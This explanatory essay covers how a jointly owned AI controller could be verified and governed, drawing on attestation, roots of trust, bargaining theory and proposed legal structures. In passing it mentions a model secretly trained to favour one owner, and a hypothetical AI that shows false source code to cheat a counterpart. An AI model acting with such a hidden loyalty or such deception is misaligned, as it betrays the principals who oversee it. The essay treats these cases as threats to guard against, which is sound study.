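# Transferring an AI controller to joint ownership: how trust in it is established and checked

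## What is transferred, and why trust is hard to start

An AI controller is an AI system, together with the software and machines around it, that makes decisions about something of value, such as access to computing power, funds or cryptographic keys. Its operator, the party that runs it from day to day, can usually redirect it alone by swapping a file or changing a setting. Transferring the controller to joint ownership means handing it to a designated group of people, organisations or states, called the principals, who then direct it together. After the transfer, no single party, including the old operator, should be able to redirect it. A verifier is anyone who checks, for one or more principals, whether the transfer has this effect.

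No one is publicly known to have transferred a frontier AI system to joint ownership. Most of the evidence on how trust in such a transfer could start comes from computer security, where researchers have worried about the same problem in ordinary computers since at least the 1980s. The rest comes from a few cases of divided control outside AI and some proposals that nobody has yet built.

Take five organisations, A to E, that share a computing cluster. A built a controller that allocates time on the cluster, and A still operates it. Members submit jobs, and a trained model decides whose job runs, when, and on how many machines. All five are now to own this controller. (They could instead build a new one under everyone's eyes and hand their authority to that, which is called joint construction.)

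The example is invented, but it closely resembles a real arrangement. The regulation that set up the European Union's joint supercomputing body defines a class of supercomputers that this body owns outright or co-owns with participating states or private partners. A separate "hosting entity" houses and operates the machine. The regulation also defines "access time", the computing time that users receive. The five organisations add a model that allocates this time.

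### Three meanings of "owned by the principals"

Joint ownership could mean that the five parties hold legal title to the controller. It could also mean that they have technical control, so only they can run, change or stop it, or that the controller's decisions serve the interests of all five. A party can have one of these without the others.

An owner whose supplier can install new software on its property shares control of that property, whatever the supplier intends. In August 2025 Ruter, a public transport operator in Oslo, tested a Chinese-made Yutong bus that, according to Newsday, it owns. EMTA's *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (2025) describes how Ruter put the new Yutong and a three-year-old Dutch bus in an isolated environment inside a mountain. Yutong had access to its bus's control systems for software updates and diagnostics, and Fortune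 (2025) reported that the company could turn the buses off remotely. Yutong disputes this. In electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025), it denies that anyone can access or control the buses from China and says that software cannot manipulate steering, braking or acceleration. Ruter spoke only of what the access could allow "in theory".

By contrast, the hosting entity of a European supercomputer can operate the machine without owning it, and can presumably also switch it off.

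The controller may treat B to E fairly before any transfer takes place. Suppose A's controller already divides cluster time among all five with perfect fairness. A still holds the deed and every password, so the fairness lasts only as long as A wants it to.

A transfer has to deliver all three, and two of them do not guarantee the third. Courts can enforce title, but slowly and usually after the damage is done. Technical control takes effect at once, but the five could jointly hold every password to a model that quietly favours A, perhaps because someone trained it to have a secret loyalty (a hidden disposition to advance one party's interests). Behaviour is what the principals care about, and it is the hardest of the three to observe.

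### What a verifier has to work with

The model inside A's controller is a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model behaves, and anyone with access to the file can copy it. To check whether the weights on the cluster are the ones the principals examined last month, a verifier compares hashes of the two files. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Matching hashes show that the files are the same, but they are not evidence that the model is any good.

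A digital signature connects a message to the holder of a key. The signer uses a private key that nobody else has, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. With signatures a machine can enforce a threshold rule, also written k-of-n, under which an action needs the approval of at least k of the n principals. Under a 3-of-5 rule any three of the five organisations can act, and any three can block an action by withholding their signatures. A forum essay called *Trustworthy Computing* sketches something very near to the running example, with AI systems as the members. Each member sends a "gateway" program a message, signed with its own private key, that approves a certain amount of computing time for a program with a certain hash. Once the signed approvals are in, the gateway launches that program. (The essay in fact asks for everyone's signature, which is the special case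 where k equals n.)

Signatures and hashes still leave B with a practical difficulty. B sits in another city. How can it know which software a machine in A's building is running? The standard answer is attestation, a signed statement by hardware of which software it has loaded. Parno, in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*, a paper from 2008, describes how this works with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a cheap security chip found in many ordinary computers:

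1. As the machine starts, its software hashes each program before running it and records the hashes in protected registers on the chip.
2. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs that number together with the contents of the registers, using a private key that should never leave it. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old answer.
4. A certificate from the chip's manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and the verifier compares the hashes with the ones it expected.

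Enclaves use much the same procedure. An enclave is a part of a processor meant to keep code and data out of reach of the machine's own operator, which is useful when the operator is A. *SoK* (2022), a survey of such designs, explains how the hardware measures the enclave at launch and then reports the measurement to a verifier in a signed statement. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) covers the commercial versions from Intel, AMD and Arm.

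After a successful attestation, B could know that the agreed weights are loaded on the right machine and still not know whom the model favours. *Ontologising Trustworthy in the Telecommunications Domain* (2023) similarly notes that secure boot, the practice of starting a machine only with approved code, gives evidence of where the code came from but none that the contents are valid.

### Where the first trust comes from

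In step 1 above, each program hashes the next, but nothing hashes the first. Security engineers call such a component a root of trust, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines in its glossary entry *roots of trust* as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". *RFC 9334*, a description of how attestation should work from the internet standards body IETF, explains that someone, typically the manufacturer, has to vouch for a root of trust because the device generates no evidence about it. A verifier who accepts an attestation is therefore usually trusting the manufacturer's word and the way its factory handles keys. The same document warns that attackers who compromise the factory's process can forge the evidence.

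Software has the same regress, as Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He altered a compiler, the program that turns readable source code into a program a machine can run. His version detected when it was compiling the Unix login program and added a second password that he knew. It also detected when it was compiling a new compiler and inserted both alterations again. He could then delete every trace from the source code, and the back door survived. He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and added that tampering is harder to detect at lower levels of the system and almost impossible to detect in the processor's built-in microcode. His subtitle suggests that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. That gives B to E little reassurance,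 since A's people wrote it.

Parno found a similar gap underneath attestation and put it into formal logic. His user, Alice, reasons with a handful of rules. If a person she trusts vouches for a computer's physical safety, the computer is physically secure. A TPM in a physically secure computer is trustworthy, a TPM in an insecure one is not, and a computer is trustworthy exactly when its TPM is. She needs one more rule to get started, because she cannot see inside the case:

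CompSaysOn(c, t) → On(t, c)

Alice assumes that if a computer reports that a TPM is inside it, then the TPM is inside it. But malware on her computer could pass her questions to a different TPM, in a machine that an attacker physically controls. That TPM is genuine, so its certificate is valid, and it attests to good software. Alice can then derive both that her computer is trusted, since the TPM is supposedly inside her secure machine, and that it is not trusted, since the same TPM is in the attacker's insecure machine.

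Parno calls this the cuckoo attack. Disconnecting the network does not stop it, because the attacker can extract the private key from a TPM in his possession and the malware can use that key to imitate the chip offline. Parno argues for repairing the last rule, so that a trusted person or a hardwired connection establishes which chip is in the computer, instead of the computer's own report. He found none of the ways to do this on 2008 hardware entirely satisfactory.

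Alice has the machine in front of her, but B is asking about machines in A's building, and a TPM is not guaranteed to be secure against someone who physically possesses it, as A does.

The problem extends beyond chips and compilers, because every check relies on a machine, tool or person that somebody supplied. If A lends the laptop, installs the checking program and sends the engineer who explains the output, a clean result is roughly as credible as A's own assurance. As Parno writes, "we must assume the user already trusts someone or something", and build from there. Trust can only move from one thing to another, and moving it is useful when the new things are fewer, simpler, or controlled by parties with opposed interests.

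*Flicker* (McCune, Parno and colleagues, 2008) takes the first of these close to its limit. It runs sensitive code in isolation and requires trust in as few as 250 additional lines of code, even if the operating system and the firmware that starts the machine are both malicious. The processor must still be trusted. *Tyche* (2025) applies the idea to cloud computing, with a small monitor that isolates the programs above it from each other. The hardware attests to the monitor and the monitor attests to the rest, so a verifier who has examined the monitor has a basis for trusting its attestations about the rest.

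Simplicity helps because people can inspect simple things. McCune, Perrig and colleagues, in *Turtles All The Way Down*, asked why a user should trust her phone to check her laptop any more than she trusts the laptop. They proposed to end the regress with a single small device that plugs into a computer and shows a green or red light, running software short enough for a person to audit. They considered having the manufacturer or a paid third party certify the device, but concluded that there was no satisfactory answer to who should do it. The gateway in *Trustworthy Computing* is also simple; it follows mechanical rules and needs no great ability, so all the members can read it. In the running example, this is an argument for having a short program count signatures and give the final yes or no, and for keeping the model away from it.

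Joint owners can use their opposed interests to check the controller, which a lone computer user like Alice cannot do. B and C can each bring their own laptop and expert. If B and C are rivals and their separate checks agree, the result can be false only if they conspired or both checks missed the same flaw. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, doubt that a single neutral inspector would work between states, because a body that all major powers would trust with such authority is extremely difficult to find or create. They propose tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips (flexHEGs), with a fully open design and a supply chain that the parties monitor to their own satisfaction. Anyone from a chip's owner up to "a quorum of states" could then control the rules on it. FlexHEGs remain a proposal, and the paper lists several unsolved technical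 problems.

Opposition between the rivals also gives less protection than it seems to when they share a supplier. If all five organisations check A's cluster with laptops built around the same processor, the processor's manufacturer is a root of trust for all of them, and their agreement gives no protection against that manufacturer.

### What A holds on the first day

Before the transfer, A has six powers over the controller, any one of which would undermine joint ownership if A kept it.

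| What A holds | What A can do with it alone | Step that removes or shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run, retrain or replace the model | The principals examine the model and record its hash; the controller loads only that file, and replacing it needs a threshold of signatures |
| Source code | Change the rules around the model, or hide a function in them | All five inspect the code, check that the running program comes from it, and approve later changes by threshold |
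| Administrator accounts | Log in, override an allocation, stop the system | The principals close A's accounts and open new ones that no single party can use |
| Signing keys | Issue updates and commands that the machines accept as genuine | The principals create new keys together, and the machines stop accepting the old ones |
| The building | Open a machine, swap a chip, cut the power | The principals inspect and seal the hardware, and share guard duty or move the machines |
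| The staff | Do any of the above on A's instructions, with knowledge that nobody wrote down | The principals direct the staff jointly, and sensitive work needs people from more than one organisation |

The rows depend on each other. If A gives up its accounts but keeps the building, it can open a machine and tamper with the chip used to verify everything else. If it gives up everything except the key that signs updates, it can still change the controller's software, as Ruter found Yutong could do with the buses it had sold. The weights pose a different problem, because A may keep copies of the files it hands over.

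Some of these powers can be eliminated entirely. For example, nobody needs A's old passwords once new ones exist. Control over the building and the staff can't be eliminated, because the cluster has to be housed somewhere and somebody has to replace broken disks. The best the five can do is make sure nobody in the room can act unobserved.

A will also have to do much of the work of removing its own powers, because on the first day nobody else knows where all the accounts are or which machines accept which keys. B to E therefore depend on A's full cooperation, and A is the only party that loses control by cooperating.

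## Terms under which each party gains by handing over

A gives up control by cooperating, so B to E have to offer terms that leave A better off than if it kept the controller to itself. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Andrew Critch (2017) studied how two parties could bargain over a shared AI system. He points out that parties who find sharing unattractive will get separate machines, and then "the jointly owned system will not exist in the first place". He adds that this could mean an arms race between states.

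The work on such terms is theoretical, consisting of some forum discussions from around 2008 and 2009 and two mathematical papers from 2017. The forum contributors mostly imagined the parties as AI systems, and some of their arguments don't apply well to organisations with staff and buildings.

### Building the machine together

Tim Freeman, a contributor to SL4, an early mailing list about advanced AI, proposed that one AI system could prove to another which program it runs by letting itself be rebuilt. Both systems watch a new machine being manufactured and the program being loaded into it. The old system then shuts down and gives everything it owns to the new one. The other system doesn't have to trust anyone's claim about the program, because it watched the whole process.

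In *trade or merge?*, a post to the same list, the cryptographer Wei Dai (2008) compared AI systems with two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on agency costs, the continuing expense of keeping managers loyal to owners. Dai thought that AI systems could merge without agency costs by building a third system and transferring all their information and assets to it. The new system would maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how much a party values it. The original systems would have to check the new one only once, while building it.

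In 2009 Dai combined the two ideas by making one change to Freeman's procedure, so that the second party also shuts down and hands its resources to the new machine. He called this secure joint construction and conjectured that it allows exactly the same cooperation as would be possible if AI systems could read each other's source code.

Dai wrote in 2008 that checking the new system during construction "seems much easier" than establishing what an existing system runs. He gave no reason, but a good one is that a newly built machine has no program until the parties load one in front of each other, whereas an existing system can lie about the program it runs. *Proof of Collusion*, an online essay about trust between AI systems, includes an exchange in which a participant called Nisan imagines being an AI that wants to cheat. The AI writes a program that cooperates if and only if its counterpart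 does, and presents it as its own source code. The counterpart reads the code, finds nothing wrong and cooperates, but is betrayed because a different program is making the AI's decisions. Nisan thought the cheat could be ruled out, but only with many safeguards combined, namely secure enclaves, secure boot, audits of chip factories and checkable proofs about chip designs.

A's controller has been in A's building for years. To trust it as it stands, B would have to rule out every change that A's people could have made in that time, including a back door like Thompson's that leaves no trace in the source code. If the five build a new controller instead, B has to watch only while they build it. Somebody still supplies the chips and the compiler, so this reduces the history B has to worry about but doesn't eliminate it.

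The advantage is much smaller for the model. Dai's builders know what their machine will pursue because they agreed on its utility function and can check that the machine was built with it. Nobody writes the weights of a trained model, and the five could watch an entire training run without learning whether the resulting model favours A.

### A game with a fallback

Participants in the 2009 discussion modeled joint construction with game theory. In the merger version of any two-player game G, each player submits a joint plan, which specifies what both players will do, and a fallback, which specifies what that player will do alone if there is no deal. If the two joint plans are identical, the joint machine carries out that plan; otherwise, both players use their fallbacks.

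Which plans can hold up? A pair of submissions is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing its own submission while the other's stays the same. The answer depends on each player's security value, the most that the player can guarantee itself whatever the others do:

security value of player i = max over i's strategies of (min over the others' strategies of i's payoff)

The strategies here can be random, and the payoff is then an average. The participants concluded that an outcome of G can be an equilibrium of the merger version exactly when it gives each player at least its security value. The proof is short:

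1. Suppose a plan gives both players at least their security values. Both submit it, each with a fallback that holds the other down to its security value. (For two players who can randomise, such a fallback always exists, by the minimax theorem.) A player who submits a different plan triggers the other's fallback and gets at most its security value, so it gains nothing.
2. Suppose a plan gives some player less than its security value. That player can submit a different plan, with its safest strategy as the fallback, and do better. The original plan was therefore not an equilibrium.

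The prisoner's dilemma shows what each party can gain by handing over control. A and B each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so without a way to enforce a deal, both defect and get 1. The security value is also 1, because defecting guarantees at least 1 and cooperating might yield 0. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, which is more than the security value, so it can be an equilibrium of the merger version.

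Dai added a step after the joint machine is built, in which each player decides whether to transfer its resources to the machine. The players program it to cooperate on behalf of both if both transfer, and to defect on behalf of the one that transferred if only one does.

| | B transfers | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A transfers | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets at least 1, B gets at most 1 |
| A holds back | A gets at most 1, B gets at least 1 | Both defect and get 1 |

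A can't lose by transferring. If B transfers too, A gets 3 instead of at most 1. If B holds back, the machine defects for A, as A would have done itself. But if A is sure that B will hold back, A also gains nothing by transferring, so both holding back (the bottom right corner of the table) is an equilibrium too. The fallback makes the handover safe, but the parties still need a reason to expect each other to transfer.

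The proof above is for two players. With five, the four who keep to the plan may have to coordinate their fallbacks to hold the fifth to its security value. The fifth can still guarantee itself that value, as before, which limits what the four can ask of A. Suppose that A's cluster is worth 40 units a year to A if A keeps it, and that B to E each have machines worth 10 units a year to their owner, which they have kept out of the cluster because they don't trust A with them. Pooled under one controller, all the machines would be worth 100. If the five split this equally, each would get 20, and A would refuse, because it needs at least 40. They could instead divide the gain of 20 from pooling equally, so that A gets 44 and the others get 14 each. They could also split the computing time equally and pay A in money.

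### Objections and replies

One participant in 2009 objected that somebody must still go first, since neither side can safely commit until it has checked that the other has, so both would wait forever. Dai replied that a joint construction involves only one new machine, which the parties can program so that no one loses by transferring early. If only one party transfers, the machine behaves exactly as that party would, and it carries out the deal only when both have transferred. The cluster's controller would likewise keep allocating A's machines the way A wants until B through E have delivered what they promised.

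This works for things the machine can hold on someone's behalf, but not for secrets. If A lets B's experts read the weights and the deal then collapses, the fallback can return A's cluster, but it can't make the experts forget what they read or delete copies they made. A would be wise to disclose its secrets late, or only in a room where the others can inspect them without taking them away.

The machine also has to determine who has really transferred authority. The same critic observed that the parties need some way to see that authority has been irrevocably transferred, which means trusting everyone who owes some allegiance to the old owner. If A hands over its passwords but an engineer loyal to A keeps a login, A has only seemed to transfer, and the machine will start carrying out the deal when it should be using the fallback.

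Another suggestion was to transfer gradually and visibly, so that neither side ever has much at stake. The critic who had complained about going first liked the idea but didn't think it solved the problem, because any scheme that removed the risk from each small step would also remove it from a single large one, and without such a scheme there is still something to lose at every step. Some resources also can't be divided, such as privileges and obligations towards outsiders. For example, A may have a supply contract with the power company and a software licence in its own name. The conditional fallback handles these resources better because it doesn't require dividing them. It can't supply an outsider's consent, though, so if the power company must agree before the contract changes hands, its consent should probably be a condition of the whole deal.

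Critics also objected that all this leaves the bargaining unsolved. Dai agreed. He wanted to show how parties could enforce an agreement without a court, and treated reaching one as a separate problem. The prisoner's dilemma shows how large that gap is. A joint plan can include a lottery, so A could propose that the machine toss a coin to choose between (3,3) and the outcome in which A defects while B cooperates. On average A would get 4 and B would get 1.5. B does worse than under plain cooperation but better than its security value of 1, so the lopsided plan is just as much an equilibrium as the fair one. By making its favourite outcome more likely, A could raise its average to about 4.3, at which point B would get no more than its security value. The theory gives no reason to settle on one of these plans over another.

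Threats make this worse. To hold another player to its security value, a player may need a fallback that also hurts itself. This doesn't come up in the prisoner's dilemma, because each player would defect anyway. In other games, a party could program a ruinous fallback into the machine to extract a better share. A participant in a later discussion thought that telling bargaining from extortion was the hardest part of the subject. The cluster's owners can avoid most of this by agreeing at the outset that the only fallback is for everyone to keep what they had.

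Dai admitted that the construction service is an assumption. Nobody in the discussion explained how two parties who distrust each other would monitor a machine's construction down to the last transistor. One component would be joint supervision of chip production, a large undertaking. Distance and cost are also obstacles, and a human being can't agree to be rebuilt.

In 2008, Dai considered a different arrangement, for minds that can't merge but can modify themselves. He suggested that a group of them could all adopt a common utility function, with a trusted third party to verify and enforce the change. These groups could combine into larger ones until only two were left, and he asked who would then act as the third party. Joint construction largely avoids this problem because both parties watch the same machine and don't need a third party. The problem returns if they hire someone to run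 the construction site. A and B could each send inspectors, and C, D and E could act as witnesses, but if the whole world has divided into two blocs, each will have to rely on its own inspections.

A further difficulty, specific to organisations, is that the parties continue to exist after the transfer. Freeman's and Dai's parties shut down and have no further opportunity to cheat, but A to E will still have staff, lawyers and possibly copies of the weights, and any of them may come to regret the deal. Stuart Russell and Andrew Critch (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, note that principals usually go on existing in the world their shared system acts in, but leave the case where they keep some active control over the system for future work.

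### What the joint machine should aim at

The parties still have to tell the machine what to do for them. Its policy, meaning the full set of rules for how it will act on whatever it observes, should at least be Pareto-optimal. This means that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another.

If the principals share the same beliefs about the world, the machine should maximise a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, according to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The weights express how much each principal counts. Dai proposed nearly the same rule in 2008, but averaged the parties' beliefs as well as their utilities. By 2009 he had concluded that this kind of averaging was not enough by itself, because it doesn't ensure that every party has a sufficient incentive to merge. The weights have to come from a bargain that gives each party at least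 what it could get alone. Critch makes the same point with an extreme case. A policy that serves the first principal and ignores the second is Pareto-optimal, but no second principal would agree to it.

Harsanyi's rule fails when the principals disagree about facts, as Critch and Russell show with a cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will see the cake's colour and then divide it between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this second policy in advance, but no fixed weights can produce it. A robot that gives Alice a weight between 1/3 and 2/3 always halves the cake. Below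 1/3 it always gives Bob everything, and above 2/3 it always gives Alice everything. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 it is indifferent between two of these choices, but however it breaks the tie, one owner expects at most 20. Dai's averaged beliefs don't help either, because the robot has no uncertainty left once it has seen the colour.

Critch derived the general rule. At every step, a Pareto-optimal machine chooses the action that maximises

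w₁ · P₁(what it has observed) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(what it has observed) · E₂[U₂]

Here P₁ is the probability that the first principal's beliefs gave to the machine's observations so far, given the machine's actions, and E₁[U₁] is the utility the first principal would now expect from the action under its own beliefs. P₂ and E₂[U₂] are defined the same way for the second principal. So the machine evaluates each principal's interests using that principal's own beliefs, and raises or lowers the weight on those interests according to how well those beliefs predicted its observations.

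Before the machine starts, a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some pair of weights. A single decision-maker would maximise the same sum if a hidden coin, biased according to the weights, decided which principal is right about everything, including values. As evidence came in, that decision-maker would use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about how the coin landed. The derivation uses the coin only to show that the best policy for the two principals is also the best policy in a problem mathematicians already know how to solve. The result extends to any number of principals, and when they all have the same beliefs, the weights never change and the result reduces to Harsanyi's rule.

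Suppose B and C start with equal weights. B puts the probability that demand for the cluster will rise next year at 0.9, and C puts it at 0.5. If demand rises, the controller multiplies B's weight by 0.9 and C's by 0.5, which gives 0.45 and 0.25. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are about 0.64 for B and 0.36 for C. If demand doesn't rise, the factors are 0.1 and 0.5, and the weights become about 0.17 for B and 0.83 for C. B has more to lose because it was more confident. The update works like a bet that both are happy to make, since each expects, by its own probabilities, that its weight will average about 0.60 next year, up from 0.5.

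The loser may not remain happy with the deal. If five such events in a row favour B, with the same disagreement each time, B's weight rises to about 0.95 and C has almost no influence left. C would probably rather withdraw its machines than honour the bet. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their approach depends on the principals remaining willing to uphold the contract after it has settled the bets. The five could set a minimum weight for each member. They would give up some of the gains expected under Critch's rule, but every member would still have a reason to keep the deal. This tradeoff seems worthwhile to me.

 

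A weighted sum also has trouble with simple division problems. If an hour on the cluster is worth the same to B and C no matter how many hours they already have, every division of the hours gives the same total under equal weights, so the rule doesn't determine which to use. If the weights are 0.51 and 0.49, B gets every hour. Critch suggests adjusting the utility functions very slightly to avoid such ties, for instance by counting each further hour as worth a little less than the one before. A participant in one of the forum discussions preferred drawing the weights by lottery, with the parties bargaining over the odds. That gives both parties a fair chance in advance, but one ends up with no computing time, which few organisations would accept.

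All of this assumes honest reporting. Critch lists several ways a principal could gain by lying. It could exaggerate how well it would do without a deal or how much the machine's decisions affect it, or it could misstate its beliefs. For example, A could claim that its cluster is worth 50 to it when the true figure is 40, and B to E would have to check that against A's accounts.

His theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and have already learned what they can from them. A has run the cluster for years and has seen usage records that the others haven't, so it can probably forecast demand better. If the controller shifts weight towards whoever forecasts best, A will gradually regain the influence it handed over. B to E should therefore get the records before they agree to any weights. Critch expects that a party in their position might give up some of its weight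 in return for such information, so A can also use the records in bargaining.

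## Choosing the principals, the legal owner and the voting rule

Once the five know what each gets from the deal, they need a legal owner for the controller and a rule for settling disagreements. They should also ask whether the benefits of joint control outweigh its drawbacks, because A could instead keep running the controller under a strict contract. The evidence on these choices is a few proposals, one AI company's stock-market filing, a precedent from the credit card industry and some arithmetic.

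### Shared control or one accountable operator

Visa began with a transfer much like A's. Bank of America owned a credit card called BankAmericard. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, an essay on the ownership of AI companies, Visa's founder Dee Hock recognised that a card system would not work if a single institution owned it. He persuaded the bank to spin the card out into a separate company, owned by the smaller banks that used it. *Shared Code* credits this joint ownership with creating the trust that let the credit card industry spread. The banks' joint ownership ended when Visa later passed to investors.

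With powerful AI, the bigger worry is that one party will seize the system. This is a central concern of Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which tentatively favours a joint project of democratic governments to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The note defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought expects each member of the project to fear losing power to the others and therefore to insist on checks. Few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so it is also safer to rely on the typical member than on one leader picked at random.

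Forethought concedes that a joint project would probably be more bureaucratic, which could make it slow or incompetent, and that more participants make secrets harder to keep. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) raises both concerns in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. He asks how an international project could prevent theft of its models when its staff would come from many countries and some might have diplomatic protection. He also compares fast AI development to a military campaign, which depends on the judgement of commanders in the field. The faster things move, he adds, the more the outcome depends on the values and competence of the people in key positions. This is a reason to choose those people carefully, and equally a reason not to let A choose them alone.

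Joint ownership also blurs liability. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) describes "responsibility gaps", in which the law can't clearly attribute an AI system's consequential action to anyone. In credit scoring, for example, responsibility is spread across the data collectors, the system's designers and the institution using it. Five joint owners would add five more parties who might be responsible, whereas today a customer whose job the controller wrongly cancels can at least complain to A.

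These objections apply most strongly to owners who vote on everything. The cluster's model already makes the urgent decisions, such as whose job runs next, and the owners need to vote only on the few that could change who controls it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar division for a partnership of states. Appointed leaders would make operational decisions themselves, under the members' oversight, to avoid the long search for consensus that has slowed some earlier multinational projects.

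Whether joint control is worth its remaining drawbacks depends on how easily B to E could leave. If they could move their jobs to a commercial cloud within a week, the threat of leaving would restrain A well enough, and a contract would be simpler. Joint control is worth more when the members can't leave, or when a party that seized the system could do irreversible damage.

### Four legal vehicles

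Forethought proposes a new intergovernmental organisation, based on the satellite consortium Intelsat, that would own the models. Companies would build them under contract. The nine suggested founders are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes are proportional to equity, of which the US gets 52% and the other eight founders share 15%. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US can make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The US would therefore need the support of at least five other founders for a major decision, and the other founders could not pass anything without the US.

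The draft treaty attached to the note leaves out the second condition, so its rule about who may invest could undo its rule about voting. Companies and further countries can buy another 23% of the equity, but only countries can vote. If companies bought all of it and the project counted only the shares that carry votes, the US would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%. That is just over two-thirds, enough under the draft to make every major decision alone. Forethought warns that many of the draft's specifics are surely wrong, and this one is easy to repair.

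Bostrom prefers that the AI system be owned by a company whose shares people and governments around the world can buy. He illustrates the voting with three classes of share, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone might buy the first class, while the other two could be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Someone with 1,001 of the 1,000-vote shares would then outvote the holders of a million one-vote shares. Ordinary shares also tend to be concentrated among a few holders. Bostrom cites an estimate that three asset managers control about 25% of the votes in the large American companies of the S&P 500.

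Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership among "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and computing power but too little to compete with the US or China alone. Members would contribute money, machines, data or staff. They would all share some licences to the results and might divide others in proportion to what they put in. The founding members would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. The proposal doesn't specify a legal owner or a voting rule, so it is unclear which members could be outvoted.

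The fourth vehicle, a trust or foundation above a company, already exists. The Collective Intelligence Project traces it to European businesses such as Novo Nordisk and Bosch, and counts OpenAI's non-profit parent as a recent example. The AI company Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan, in which the trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before offering shares to the public, the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board through a special class of stock that has no other general vote and no claim on profits.

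A different special share, owned by a company that the seven co-founders formed, carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a report on the final prospectus, each founder has one vote on how to use this share, and a majority usually decides. This is a 4-of-7 rule when all seven are members, and the chief executive can't use the share alone. The founders can lose the share if fewer than three of them are eligible for 90 days in a row, but only after a further 450 days.

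How much the trust controls is debatable. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive and must act through the directors it elects. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, but he expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

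| Vehicle | Who holds title | How votes are allotted | Who can be outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| International project (Forethought) | A new intergovernmental organisation | By equity, with 52% for the US and no votes for companies | Everyone except the US |
| Widely held company (Bostrom) | The company | By share, with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each | Holders of ordinary shares |
| Partnership of middle-sized states (Abecassis and colleagues) | Left to the founding members | Left to the founding members | Not settled |
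| Trust above a company (Anthropic) | The company | The trust elects most directors; the founders' share has 50.1% of general votes | Public shareholders on general matters; founders on most board seats |

The five organisations want to be protected from each other, so a trust suits them less well than it suits owners who want to protect a purpose from their own future interests. At Anthropic, the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, so no outside party appoints its own trustee. If the five copied this, they would have to find trustees whom they all trusted, which is the same problem as finding a neutral inspector. They would avoid this problem by owning a company directly, as the banks owned Visa.

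### Why title and keys have to go together

Courts recognise legal title, but nothing in the hardware enforces it. In the project Forethought proposes, the new organisation would own every model, but half the computing power would be on American soil, and the US could take full control of the data centres once AGI exists. Forethought therefore adds kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use. It would also encrypt the weights and split them among the founders, if this is technically feasible, so that at least two-thirds of the founders would have to act together to decrypt them. Abecassis and colleagues have a similar worry about rented machines, because a foreign provider could manipulate a model's behaviour or cut off access, whatever the contract said.

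Sharing the keys without transferring legal title creates the opposite problem. Suppose the five set up the machines to obey only jointly signed instructions, but A never transfers ownership and then goes bankrupt. A's creditors have a claim on its property, which still includes the cluster and probably the weights, and they can ask a court to order the others to give up control. The court can't produce the signatures itself, but it can fine or jail people who refuse to sign. A company that bought A could ask for the same order.

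Even if an owner holds both the title and the keys, the government of the country where the machines are located can still threaten that ownership. Bostrom discusses nationalisation, punitive taxes and laws that force foreign shareholders to sell. His defences include treaties, foreign holding companies for intellectual property, data centres in several countries, and shares held by politically influential people, who would lose money if the government seized the company.

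He also suggests a technical defence. Each of M countries gets a key and regularly sends a signed message to the data centres, which keep operating only while at least N messages arrive. With nine countries and N set at 4, at least six would have to stay silent to halt the machines. The scheme makes seizure less attractive but can't return what the state has taken. If the state also gets a readable copy of the weights, it can run the model on other machines.

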